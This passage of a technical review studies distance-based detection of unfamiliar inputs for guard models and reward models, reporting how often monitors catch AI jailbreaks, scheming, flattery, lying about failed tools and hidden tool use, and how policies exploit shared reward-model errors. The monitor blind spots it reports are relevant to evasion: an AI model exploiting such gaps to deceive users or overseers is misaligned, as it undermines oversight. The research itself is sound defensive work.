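| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
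| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding the Mahalanobis distance to a guard model raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught from 38.8% to 44.8%. That average includes unsafe conversations of a familiar kind, of which the guard model alone already caught 90.8%. On the seven new kinds of failure, the distance added about seven percentage points, mostly by catching more jailbreaks and scheming. The combination still missed more than nine in ten of the conversations involving tools or insecure code.

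The gain also depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. On the paper's average, adding the distance raised the share caught by only 1.2 percentage points when 0.5% of safe conversations could be flagged, but by 12.2 points when 2% could. The paper's tables give slightly different results at 1%, so small differences between methods deserve little weight. Larger guard models did better in both model families tested, but a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with both perplexity and distance, caught slightly more than one with 32 billion parameters on its own.

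### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

Feng and colleagues also translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% when combined with perplexity, and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis test therefore detected nearly all of the unfamiliar text, but in doing so it wrongly marked harmless conversations as unsafe.

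Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6% without changing the share of unsafe conversations caught. To see how so few examples can have such a large effect, suppose that translation into Swahili moves every feature vector by the same amount in the same direction, adding q to the squared distance. If a small share p of the fitting data contains this shift, the covariance grows in that direction and the shift's contribution falls to about q / (1 + pq). With 20 Swahili conversations among 40,000, p is 0.0005, and a contribution of 5,000 falls to about 1,430.

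The repair also gives the shift less weight in harmful Swahili conversations. Detecting them then depends largely on the guard model, whose safety training included no Swahili.

### Familiar answers can be false

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether distance can detect hallucinations, which are statements supported by neither the supplied text nor the knowledge the model is expected to have. They used three open models and four tasks: answering from supplied documents, giving short factual answers, writing long factual answers, and declining questions about things that do not exist. They ranked the estimators by AUROC for each combination of model and task. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst in 10 of the 12 rankings.

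They suggest that the distance measures how typical a response is, and that a false response can be typical because the same model produces both true and false ones. For example, an invented date of birth can look just like a real one. They add that the choice of layer, fitting data and background text may also have affected the results.

The study tested whether the distance finds errors, not whether it separates familiar from unfamiliar prompts. The result still means that a small distance is weak evidence that a model's output is correct.

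### Features that discard the difference

A network learns features that help with its training task, and may not keep distinctions that the task doesn't need. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrated this with an image classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that tell cats from dogs, and the features of dog photographs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis test detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A better covariance estimate or threshold cannot solve this, because two inputs with the same features always have the same distance.

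To estimate how much information the features had lost, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Ordinary detectors are trained without the unfamiliar images, so the researchers treat this classifier's performance as an upper limit for any detector that uses the same features. On a difficult near-OOD benchmark, its AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect, even with the largest image model they tested. The limit is only approximate because the Mahalanobis test can draw curved boundaries that a linear classifier cannot.

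Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text. When they plotted the two main directions of a guard model's features, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Many flattering or controlling responses lay along the same line, although the guard model's training data contained no such failures. The researchers think the model's features had lost distinctions that were irrelevant to its training.

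They also report that the distance gave the largest relative gains on conversations far from the line, such as those involving tools or insecure code, but those gains start from detection rates near zero. For the model in the plot, the share of insecure code caught rose from 0% to 3.2%, while the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. The plot is therefore of little use for judging where the distance helps in practice.

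In Feng and colleagues' experiment, features from the original model before safety training worked less well than the guard model's features, even though safety training may discard useful distinctions. On the paper's average, distances computed from the original model's features raised the share of unsafe conversations caught from 38.8% to at most 40.0%, compared with 44.8% for the guard model's features. One possible reason is that a general-purpose model retains many more distinctions, most of them unrelated to safety, so the useful ones are hard to find.

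### Differences hidden among irrelevant features

Li and colleagues measured this problem on image classifiers by keeping only some of the highest-variance directions in the features. They used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions to keep and how many. This raised the Mahalanobis test's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, so the features contained useful information that the full distance obscured.

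A developer cannot choose the best directions in advance. The 32 directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others. The relative distance is designed to remove irrelevant variation without using any unfamiliar inputs, but for the vision transformers in the same study it barely improved on the plain distance and sometimes made detection worse.

The Mahalanobis test rescales features by their variance, which amplifies low-variance directions and can help or hurt detection. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) links the test's success on ordinary image classifiers to useful information in those directions. Features from some other kinds of network did not always have this property, and the paper advises caution with new architectures and datasets. Li and colleagues found a case where the amplification did harm.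 As they moved the covariance of an image classifier's features step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike, the Gaussian fitted the familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better.

### Other weaknesses and their repairs

The test may also fail because it assumes a Gaussian distribution, in which case fitting a more flexible distribution could help. In *mad research update 2*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried this on a Llama model trained to behave oddly in certain situations, looking for unusual internal activity when the odd behaviour occurred. A normalising flow, a neural network that can represent complicated distributions, performed as well as the Mahalanobis distance. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activity using a small number of active components, gave similar results. None of the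 methods detected the odd behaviour reliably, so the shape of the distribution was probably not the main obstacle.

The test's score can also depend on the length of the feature vector rather than its direction. Müller and Hein's fix, described above, is to divide each vector by its length, and they tested it on image models. Many language models already have a normalisation layer just before the output that removes most differences in length, so the fix should matter less for features taken after that layer than before it.

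How much the test helps can depend on which token's features it uses. In Feng and colleagues' main experiment, using the guard model's features at the last token raised their average from 38.8% to 44.8%. Averaging the same model's features over all tokens gave 39.3%, and taking the largest value of each feature across tokens gave 40.6%. They suggest this is because training adjusts the guard model through its output at the last token, and because only that token's features can reflect the whole conversation in a model that reads from left to right.

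Averaging sometimes works, however. Yang and colleagues averaged features from the second-to-last layer and caught almost all the jailbreaks they tested, perhaps because a cipher or a translation changes nearly every token. But when an assistant lies about a failed tool, only a few tokens may be unusual. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity failed on such conversations because averaging over the whole text diluted the signal.

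Text length can distort a comparison even when the detector doesn't measure it directly. In Agnimo and colleagues' document-based task, the largest Llama model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Counting tokens detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 75%, better than any of the uncertainty estimators. Among responses of similar length, token count was close to useless. Researchers can guard against this by reporting a length-only baseline and comparing inputs of similar length. Feng and colleagues checked for this problem and report that length and text complexity could not easily separate their unfamiliar conversations from the familiar ones.

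### Does feature distance answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot rescue the test, because it asks whether an input's features are unusual for the training data when it should ask whether the input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)],

where ID means in-distribution. The Mahalanobis distance estimates only p(x | ID). It contains no information about p(x | OOD), which describes where unfamiliar inputs tend to fall.

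They give an example with a single feature, in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from the familiar mean gives an AUROC of about 85.5%, even though the Gaussian describes the familiar data perfectly. Using the raw value of the feature as the score gives about 92.1%. The distance does worse because it gives inputs at −2 and +2 the same score, although unfamiliar inputs almost never fall at −2. Choosing the better score requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

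The argument applies to any kind of data, but Li and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance only on images. Their one experiment on text instead used scores computed from a classifier's outputs, so it is unclear how large the resulting errors are for language models.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* points out that some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks and disappear when the benchmarks are corrected. One example is the benchmark described earlier that labelled a category from the training data as OOD. But the paper finds a gap between detectors that were given unfamiliar examples and detectors that were not, which supports Li and colleagues' main claim.

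A better reply is that the test can be useful without answering their question. Feng and colleagues used distance to supplement a guard model and caught more of the new failures without examples of them. Developers can also make the test more precise without describing future dangers, by collecting harmless unfamiliar inputs after release and adding them to the fitting data, as with the Swahili conversations.

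Unusual features are also a reason to be cautious about a reward model's score, even when the input comes from the training distribution. The model learned its feature weights from the range of features in its training data, so its score for an input far outside that range is an extrapolation. This argument applies only to large distances. If training has discarded the difference between a correct answer and a new kind of wrong answer, the two can have the same score and the same small distance from the training data.

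## When should reward variance behave like a distance?

Many reward functions can fit the same training data. They have to give similar scores where the data are dense, but they can diverge elsewhere, so the variance of their scores should rise with distance from the data. For a Bayesian linear model on fixed features, the variance is almost exactly the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of training examples. Real reward models differ from this case in several ways. Most importantly, they learn from comparisons, so variance can rank two inputs in the opposite order from distance.

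### Methods of computing the variance

The most direct way to estimate reward uncertainty is to train several reward models separately and take the variance of the scores they give an input. The models start from different random weights or train on the data in a different order, and sometimes each trains on a different random sample of the comparisons. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey mainly of classifiers, describes such ensembles as the standard by which researchers judge other methods. Ensembles commonly have five models, which require five times as much training compute and storage as one.

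Ensembles need less compute when their members share most of the network. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) ran each prompt and response once through a frozen language model, then passed its last-layer features to ten small networks, or heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. To keep the heads from converging on the same function, they penalised each one for moving away from its random initial weights. After 40,000 comparisons, the ten heads predicted individual preferences about as well as a single head, but predicted groups of preferences jointly much better. The disagreement between heads therefore helped identify which predictions might be wrong together.

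Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. In the LoRA ensembles that *RewardUQ* describes, each member has its own corrections throughout the network and its own linear head. The members can therefore learn different features, which separate heads on one frozen network cannot do.

Two other methods need only one trained model. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training, scores the same input repeatedly and takes the variance of the scores. The Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the centre of a Gaussian distribution over plausible weights, and uses the curvature of the training loss to set its width. The more steeply the loss rises as a weight moves from its trained value, the more precisely the data determine that weight, and the narrower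 the distribution is. Developers usually apply the approximation only to the last layer, which gives a simple formula for the variance but ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) also uses a single model, but changes its hidden and output layers so that uncertainty rises with distance. Its output layer is a version of the linear model below.

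### The linear case

Let v be the feature vector of an input and θᵀv its reward, where the weights θ are unknown. Suppose that, before any training, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and precision λ (precision is one divided by variance). Each training example consists of a feature vector vᵢ and a score yᵢ, which equals θᵀvᵢ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the log probability of θ given the data is

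−½ λθᵀθ − ½ sum of (yᵢ − θᵀvᵢ)² + constant.

This is quadratic in θ, so the distribution of θ after training is Gaussian. Its precision matrix comes from the quadratic terms:

A = λI + sum of vᵢvᵢᵀ.

The covariance of the weights is A⁻¹, so the variance of the reward at a new input v is vᵀA⁻¹v. Each training example raises the precision only in the direction of its own feature vector. The scores yᵢ do not appear in A, so the variance, like the Mahalanobis distance, depends only on where the training inputs lie. It would be the same if every training score had the opposite sign.

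If the n training vectors have mean zero and covariance Σ, then A = λI + nΣ, and

vᵀA⁻¹v = (1/n) vᵀ(Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹v.

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by n, except that the prior adds λ/n to the variance of the features in every direction. The added term has much the same effect as the shrinkage described earlier, and it gets smaller as n grows.

The earlier example had two features with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9. With 100 centred training points, unit noise and a prior precision of 1, the data contribute a precision of 190 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 10 along the diagonal through (1, −1), and the prior raises these to 191 and 11. Both points have a squared length of 2, so the reward variance is 2/191 = 0.0105 at (1, 1) and 2/11 = 0.182 at (1, −1). The variance is 17.4 times as large at (1, −1), while the squared Mahalanobis distance is 19 times as large,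 at 20 compared with 1.05.

The prior matters more in directions where the training features barely vary, and a network with thousands of features can have many such directions. Suppose a third, uncorrelated feature has a variance of only 0.0001. A step of 0.1 along it adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, enough to trigger almost any test on so few features. But it adds only 0.01/1.01 = 0.0099 to the reward variance, less than the total variance at the ordinary point (1, 1). Under the prior, very large weights are unlikely, so a small step is unlikely to change the reward much, even in a direction the training data never covered.

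Another difference is that the Mahalanobis distance is zero at the training mean, whereas the variance of a linear reward is zero at the zero vector, where θᵀv is 0 whatever the weights are. With a single feature that has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, an input at 0 is ten standard deviations from the mean, yet its reward variance is zero. Adding a constant term to the reward solves this. With a negligible prior on all the weights, the variance becomes (1 + D²)/n, where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean and the 1 comes from uncertainty about the constant.

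Even with a constant term, both the variance and the distance from a single Gaussian are low in an empty gap between two clusters of training inputs. These low values are justified if the reward is linear, because the data on either side then determine the reward in the gap. If the reward is not linear, the predicted reward in the gap can be wrong even though both values are low.

### What changes with preference data

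Reward models usually learn from comparisons rather than scores. Let d = v⁺ − v⁻ be the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss for the comparison is −log p, where p = σ(θᵀd), and its second derivative with respect to θᵀd is p(1 − p). The Laplace approximation therefore gives

A = λI + sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ.

The variance of a single score is still vᵀA⁻¹v, while the variance of the difference between two scores is (v − v′)ᵀA⁻¹(v − v′).

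The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model's predicted probability p is 0.5, and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A comparison with an obvious winner adds little information because almost any plausible θ would predict its result. *RewardUQ* omits these weights in its experiments because they change whenever θ does, which would require recalculating the whole sum. Omitting them treats every comparison as equally informative and, when the prior is negligible, makes the variance at least four times too small. A scaling factor can correct any constant part of that error.

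Replacing v with d has a larger effect. Whatever the shared prompt adds equally to both feature vectors cancels out of d. In the example, suppose all the variation along (1, 1) comes from the prompts, perhaps from their topics, and all the variation along (1, −1) comes from the responses. Two independent responses to one prompt then differ only along (1, −1), where their difference has a variance of 0.2. If all 100 comparisons are close to even, they add 100 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 5 to the precision in that direction, raising it from 1 to 6. They add nothing along (1, 1), where the precision stays at 1.

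The variance of a single score is now 2/1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 2/6 = 0.33 at (1, −1). The point with the smaller Mahalanobis distance has six times the variance. More comparisons of the same kind would not reduce the variance at (1, 1), because it comes entirely from the prior.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that the uncertainty of a single score is not well defined under the Bradley-Terry model, because of the arbitrary offset C(x) described earlier. A Bayesian model gives a definite uncertainty once someone chooses a prior, but in directions that depend only on the prompt, that uncertainty is set entirely by the prior.

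The difference between two scores doesn't have this problem, but its variance may not show that a prompt is unfamiliar. Suppose the responses to a prompt lie near (5, 5), where the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 26, above the 99% cut-off of 9.21. Two responses at (5.2, 4.8) and (4.8, 5.2) differ by (0.4, −0.4), so the variance of their reward difference is 0.32/6 = 0.053. Two responses to an ordinary prompt, at (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2), would give the same variance.

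This is right if the prompt and the response contribute to the reward separately. But what makes a good answer often depends on the question, and a language model's features can reflect that. An unfamiliar prompt can then push the difference between two responses in a new direction and raise its variance. Cancellation is therefore a tendency whose strength depends on the features.

### Measuring uncertainty about the right quantity

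Combining the uncertainties of two scores can exaggerate the uncertainty of their comparison. *RewardUQ* gives each score an interval and bounds the probability of a preference by comparing the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. This adds the two uncertainties together, even if they come from the same unknown offset. For the two responses near (5, 5), each score has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the sum is about 14, while the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.23.

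Several reinforcement learning methods avoid the problem because they use only differences between rewards. They generate several responses to one prompt and subtract the average reward of the others from each response's reward. Xu and colleagues write the result as an average of pairwise reward differences, so any offset for the prompt cancels. Developers who want to know how reliable this training signal is should therefore compute the variance of the differences.

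The penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², described earlier as a way to centre scores, also makes the variance of single scores behave more like a distance. For a linear head, each comparison adds a multiple of (v⁺ + v⁻)(v⁺ + v⁻)ᵀ to A. The prompt's contribution doubles in this sum instead of cancelling as it does in the difference v⁺ − v⁻. In the example, a penalty of 0.01 times the squared sum raises the precision along (1, 1) from 1 to about 16. The variance of a single score falls from 2 to 0.12 at (1, 1), and from 50 to 3.1 at (5, 5).

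The variance is now low for familiar prompts and higher for unfamiliar ones, so it can help detect unfamiliar prompts. But this difference comes from training the model to give each prompt an average score of about zero, which provides no information about which responses people prefer. High variance of this kind is therefore stronger evidence that the prompt is unfamiliar than that the model will misrank the responses.

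Xu and colleagues avoid the offset by using a model that takes the prompt and both responses together as input and directly predicts the difference in reward. The model does not score each response separately, so there is no individual score to which an offset could apply. Its features describe the whole text rather than the difference between two feature vectors, so the prompt does not cancel out of the uncertainty calculation. Its uncertainty can therefore increase when the prompt is unfamiliar, even if the two responses differ in a familiar way.

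### Distance between gradients

The linear formula extends to a whole network if the plausible weights all lie close to the trained ones. A small change in the weights then changes the reward by approximately the dot product of that change and g, the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights. If the weights have covariance C, the variance of the reward is about gᵀCg. For a linear head, g is the feature vector v, which gives the earlier formula.

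Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, study estimates of this form and prove that one of them equals a squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of training examples. Each training example has a gradient that shows how its log probability would change with the weights. If C is the inverse of the average outer product of these gradients, then gᵀCg is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training gradients to g. The proof assumes that training has converged to an optimum, where the training gradients average to zero, so their average outer product is also their covariance.

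Treating the variance estimate as a distance requires little more than differentiable functions and a converged model. It equals the true posterior variance only under much stronger conditions, such as a unique optimum. Schmitt and colleagues note that neural networks typically do not meet these conditions. The estimate may therefore correctly describe how unusual an input is for the network but not how uncertain the input's reward is.

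Distance between gradients can differ from distance between last-layer features. Two inputs with identical last-layer features get the same reward, but their gradients can differ because the reward can depend on earlier weights in different ways for each input. A gradient method that covers the whole network might therefore detect differences that a last-layer method cannot.

In preference training, the gradient of a comparison's log probability, log p, is (1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻), where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' rewards. Here too, anything the prompt contributes equally to both gradients cancels. The distance for a single score can therefore be very large, or depend mainly on the correction used to make the matrix invertible, while the distance for a difference between two scores remains meaningful.

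The full matrix is also far too large to compute. For a model with seven billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations. The simplest keeps only the diagonal, which ignores all correlations between weights. In the original linear example, the Mahalanobis distance distinguishes (1, 1) from (1, −1) only because of the off-diagonal entries of A. The diagonal entries are both 101, so the approximation would give both inputs a variance of 2/101.

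A diagonal approximation can still be useful. Schmitt and colleagues tested a gradient method that uses one on a smaller version of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, and compared it with dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble gave the best uncertainty estimates on average, but the gradient method came close with much less computation. The test did not involve language or preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

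### When features merge different inputs

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives different inputs nearly the same features, as the image classifier described earlier did with cats and dogs. The mathematical relationship between variance and distance still holds, but neither reflects how different the inputs are. When an input has a small distance, low variance is therefore not independent confirmation that the input is familiar.

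In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), Liu, Padhy and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty should rise with distance from the training data. They imagine choosing predictions to minimise the worst possible loss when nothing is known about the correct labels outside the training domain. The best strategy is to trust the model inside the domain and give every label the same probability outside it. For a comparison between two responses, that means giving each a 50% chance of being preferred. This strategy requires a way to judge whether an input is inside the domain, so they want a model that is sensitive to distance.

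The argument assumes the worst about unfamiliar inputs, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is conservative. The English-trained reward model performed well on French posts, so replacing its predictions with 50% would have discarded useful information. Distance justifies some caution, but how much depends on how well the model generalises.

SNGP changes two parts of the network to make uncertainty rise with distance from the training data. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model in which inputs with similar features have similar scores. The new layer applies a cosine to many fixed random combinations of the hidden features h, producing a vector φ(h). It then applies a Bayesian linear model to φ(h), so the score's variance is φ(h)ᵀA⁻¹φ(h), where A is built from the transformed training features.

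Because of the cosine, SNGP's variance depends on how close an input is to the training examples, rather than how far it is from their mean. With a linear head on the original features, making v ten times longer multiplies the variance by 100. A Gaussian process's variance also rises as an input moves away from the training data, but it levels off at its prior value. It can also be high in an empty gap between two clusters, where the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to both may be close to zero.

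The other change, spectral normalisation, limits how much the hidden layers can stretch the distances between inputs. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g never changes by more than α times the change in x, and α is below 1, the correction cannot cancel the difference between two inputs. After m blocks, the distance between them is at least (1 − α)ᵐ and at most (1 + α)ᵐ times the original distance.

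This guarantee can be weak in a deep network. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, the distance could shrink to about a thousandth of its size or grow 58-fold. A smaller α gives a tighter guarantee but restricts what the network can learn. Exact preservation is impossible when the features have fewer dimensions than the input, and Liu and colleagues consider it undesirable, so they aim only to preserve distances approximately.

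*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced SNGP, tested spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process output layer on a two-dimensional example with two crescent-shaped classes. Only the combination had low confidence away from the training data. Spectral normalisation alone improved the features, but the ordinary output layer remained confident far from the data. With the Gaussian process alone, merged features still led to confident predictions near the unfamiliar class. The paper also tested SNGP on a language model that classified user requests. Its calibration and detection of out-of-scope requests were competitive with those of an ensemble, and it took about as long to run as a single network.

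Xu and colleagues adapted SNGP to preferences. Their model computes a difference in reward, g, and divides it by

u = √(1 + c φᵀA⁻¹φ),

where c is a scaling factor and A uses the p(1 − p) weights given above. An unfamiliar pair has a larger u, which moves the predicted preference towards 50%. If g is 2, the model predicts a preference with 88% confidence when u is 1, but with only 73% confidence when u is 2. They applied spectral normalisation only to the linear output layer in each transformer block, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly hold for their model. Whether its uncertainty rises on unfamiliar text is a question for experiments.

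### When ensemble members are too similar

An ensemble's variance can be small because the data determine the reward or because the training method makes every member alike. Linear heads are an extreme example of the second case. If several heads use the same frozen features and the same comparisons, with the usual penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, which every head will reach if trained for long enough. Their variance is then zero for every input, even those far from the training data.

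Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the heads different by penalising each one for moving away from its own random starting point, but this alone doesn't reproduce the Bayesian variance. If linear heads learn from identical scores and their starting points are drawn from the prior, their variance is λvᵀA⁻²v instead of vᵀA⁻¹v. In the original example, (1, −1) would have about 300 times the variance of (1, 1), rather than 17.4 times. Adding independent random noise to each head's training scores gives the Bayesian variance exactly.

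The training loss of a neural network has more than one minimum, so networks trained separately from different random starting points can reach different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the success of full ensembles to this variety and report that methods with shared weights usually have less of it. In one such method, each member is a small modification of a common network, and the members behave almost identically. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may have a similar problem, since they start with the same features and mistaken associations.

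Small ensembles also give noisy estimates of variance. If the scores are Gaussian, the sample variance of five members falls between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance 95% of the time. An experiment could therefore find only a moderate correlation between sample variance and distance even if the true variance were determined entirely by distance.

Monte Carlo dropout can fail for a different reason. If dropout switches off each feature with probability q just before a linear head, and scales up the remaining features to compensate, the variance of the reward is

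q/(1 − q) × sum of θⱼ²vⱼ².

The variance from dropout in the last layer depends on the size of each feature and its weight, but not on the covariance of the training features. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same variance, however strongly the features are correlated in the training data. Collecting more data reduces the variance only if it makes the weights smaller. Dropout in earlier layers has more complicated effects, but the method still doesn't guarantee that the variance rises with distance from the training data.

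### Nonlinear heads and probabilities

Reward variance can also stop growing with distance when the heads have hidden layers. Suppose each head computes a·tanh(wv), where v is a single feature and tanh is a function that approaches −1 and 1 at its extremes. Near zero, the heads' scores spread apart as v grows. Once v is large, every head with a positive w gives a score close to its own value of a, so the variance levels off while the Mahalanobis distance keeps growing. With some other nonlinear heads, the variance can rise and fall several times as an input moves away from the data.

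The same thing can happen when researchers convert scores into probabilities, even if the head is linear. Suppose an ensemble predicts a reward difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. One standard deviation either side of the mean gives preference probabilities of 69% and 77%. If the difference in features becomes five times as large in the same direction, the mean rises to 5 and the standard deviation to 1. The variance of the reward difference is now 25 times higher, exactly as the linear formula predicts, but the corresponding probabilities are 98.2% and 99.8%. A researcher who used the variance of the probability would conclude that the ensemble was more certain farther from the data.

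## Does reward variance in fact rise with distance from the training data?

No published study appears to have correlated reward variance with Mahalanobis distance on the same inputs to an ordinary reward model, so the existing evidence is indirect. Reward models disagree more about a policy's responses after reinforcement learning has moved the policy away from the training data, although part of that increase may have other causes. Ensembles of image classifiers also disagree more on unfamiliar images, but hardly more than the lower confidence of their individual members would predict. One experiment on reward models found higher variance at smaller distances, but it compared only three policies and has too many flaws to provide much evidence. Variance is probably higher, on average, far from the training data, but it is unknown how closely variance follows distance from one input to the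 next.

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of variance methods for reward models, covering ensembles of small heads, LoRA ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian linear head. It trains models on up to 273,000 comparisons and tests them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, but it measures accuracy and calibration, not how variance relates to distance. For some methods, a high correlation between variance and distance would mostly follow from how the variance is defined. The Bayesian head's uncertainty is already a distance in feature space, and Schmitt and colleagues proved that their estimate is a distance in gradient space. The question remains open for ensembles, because their variance comes from training rather than from a formula.

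### Similar accuracy, different scores

The best evidence that variance rises under distribution shift comes from Eisenstein and colleagues. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model from Google, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and their sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every copy five times, with different seeds, on each of three tasks: scoring summaries of Reddit posts, replies from an assistant, and the factual consistency of news summaries. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

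On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones ranked Reddit summaries correctly 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all sizes and tasks.

Two reward models that are each right 71% of the time can still give different scores, because they can make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues drew pairs of summaries of the same post from the initial policy and compared which summary the largest reward models preferred. Two models agreed on 86% of pairs if they shared a pretraining seed and 78% if they did not. The models therefore disagreed considerably before any optimisation had changed the policy.

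In a test of the effect of optimisation, one reward model picked the best of n summaries and the others scored its choice. The table gives the average amount by which the choosing model's score exceeded the other models' scores.

| Model size | Pretraining seed of the other models | Gap at n = 2 | Gap at n = 64 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Same | 0.018 | 0.077 | 4.3 |
| 220 million | Different | 0.066 | 0.283 | 4.3 |
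| 770 million | Same | 0.040 | 0.163 | 4.1 |
| 770 million | Different | 0.140 | 0.559 | 4.0 |
| 3 billion | Same | 0.064 | 0.250 | 3.9 |
| 3 billion | Different | 0.150 | 0.532 | 3.5 |

Selection alone would make the gap grow, even if the variance were the same for every response, though Eisenstein and colleagues interpret the growth as disagreement on out-of-distribution responses. The highest-scoring of 64 summaries wins partly because the model used to choose it scores it too high, and the other models don't fully share that error. If the errors are Gaussian and equally large for all responses, the gap is proportional to the expected maximum of n draws from a standard Gaussian. That maximum is 0.56 for n = 2 and 2.34 for n = 64, a ratio of 4.2, and the observed ratios range from 3.5 to 4.3. The table is therefore good evidence that reward models disagree, but it gives no sign that their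 variance is higher for the responses that win among 64.

Their reinforcement learning experiment is better evidence that reward variance rises with distance. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries of each post from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when a weak KL penalty let the policy move furthest. It was also lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds.

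Rank correlation can also fall because training makes the responses more alike in quality, even if the models' errors grow no larger. Suppose each model's score is the response's quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 across the five responses, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8. If training reduces the standard deviation of quality to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5. The averages also include pairs containing the reward model used for training, and training favours responses that this model overrates. Reporting the variance of score differences at each step, alongside the rank correlation, would separate these explanations.

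The effect of the pretraining seed is clearer. In the table, the gap between models with the same pretraining seed is only about a quarter to a half as large as the gap between models with different ones. An ensemble whose members all start from one pretrained network, which is the usual kind and takes less compute to train, therefore misses much of the disagreement. Its variance could change with distance differently from that of an ensemble with several pretraining seeds, so a result for one kind may not hold for the other.

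### Errors that every member shares

Ensemble members give similar rewards to some responses that are far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways that trained policies differed from both the initial policy and the preference data. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the replies from the policy trained on the whole ensemble and from each of three policies trained on a single member.

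Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case the ensemble members favoured the same change, so combining their scores did not prevent it.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. They cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the two options are about equally good, but underestimate it far from the training data.

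However, rewards can vary across models even when all the models reward the same change. Suppose five linear reward models are trained on data in which people slightly prefer longer summaries, and the reward for each extra standard deviation of length averages 0.5 across the models, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A summary one standard deviation longer than average gains 0.5 ± 0.05, and one ten standard deviations longer gains 5 ± 0.5. The variance and the squared distance are both 100 times larger for the longer summary, but every model still gives it a much higher reward.

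Variance could therefore correlate perfectly with distance even when the members share errors. It could also have no correlation with distance, if the members' scores level off at extreme lengths and converge. The experiment tracked only the length and format of the responses, so its results don't show which happened. In either case, a developer who checks only whether the members agree on the better response would see no warning.

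### Variance at equal confidence

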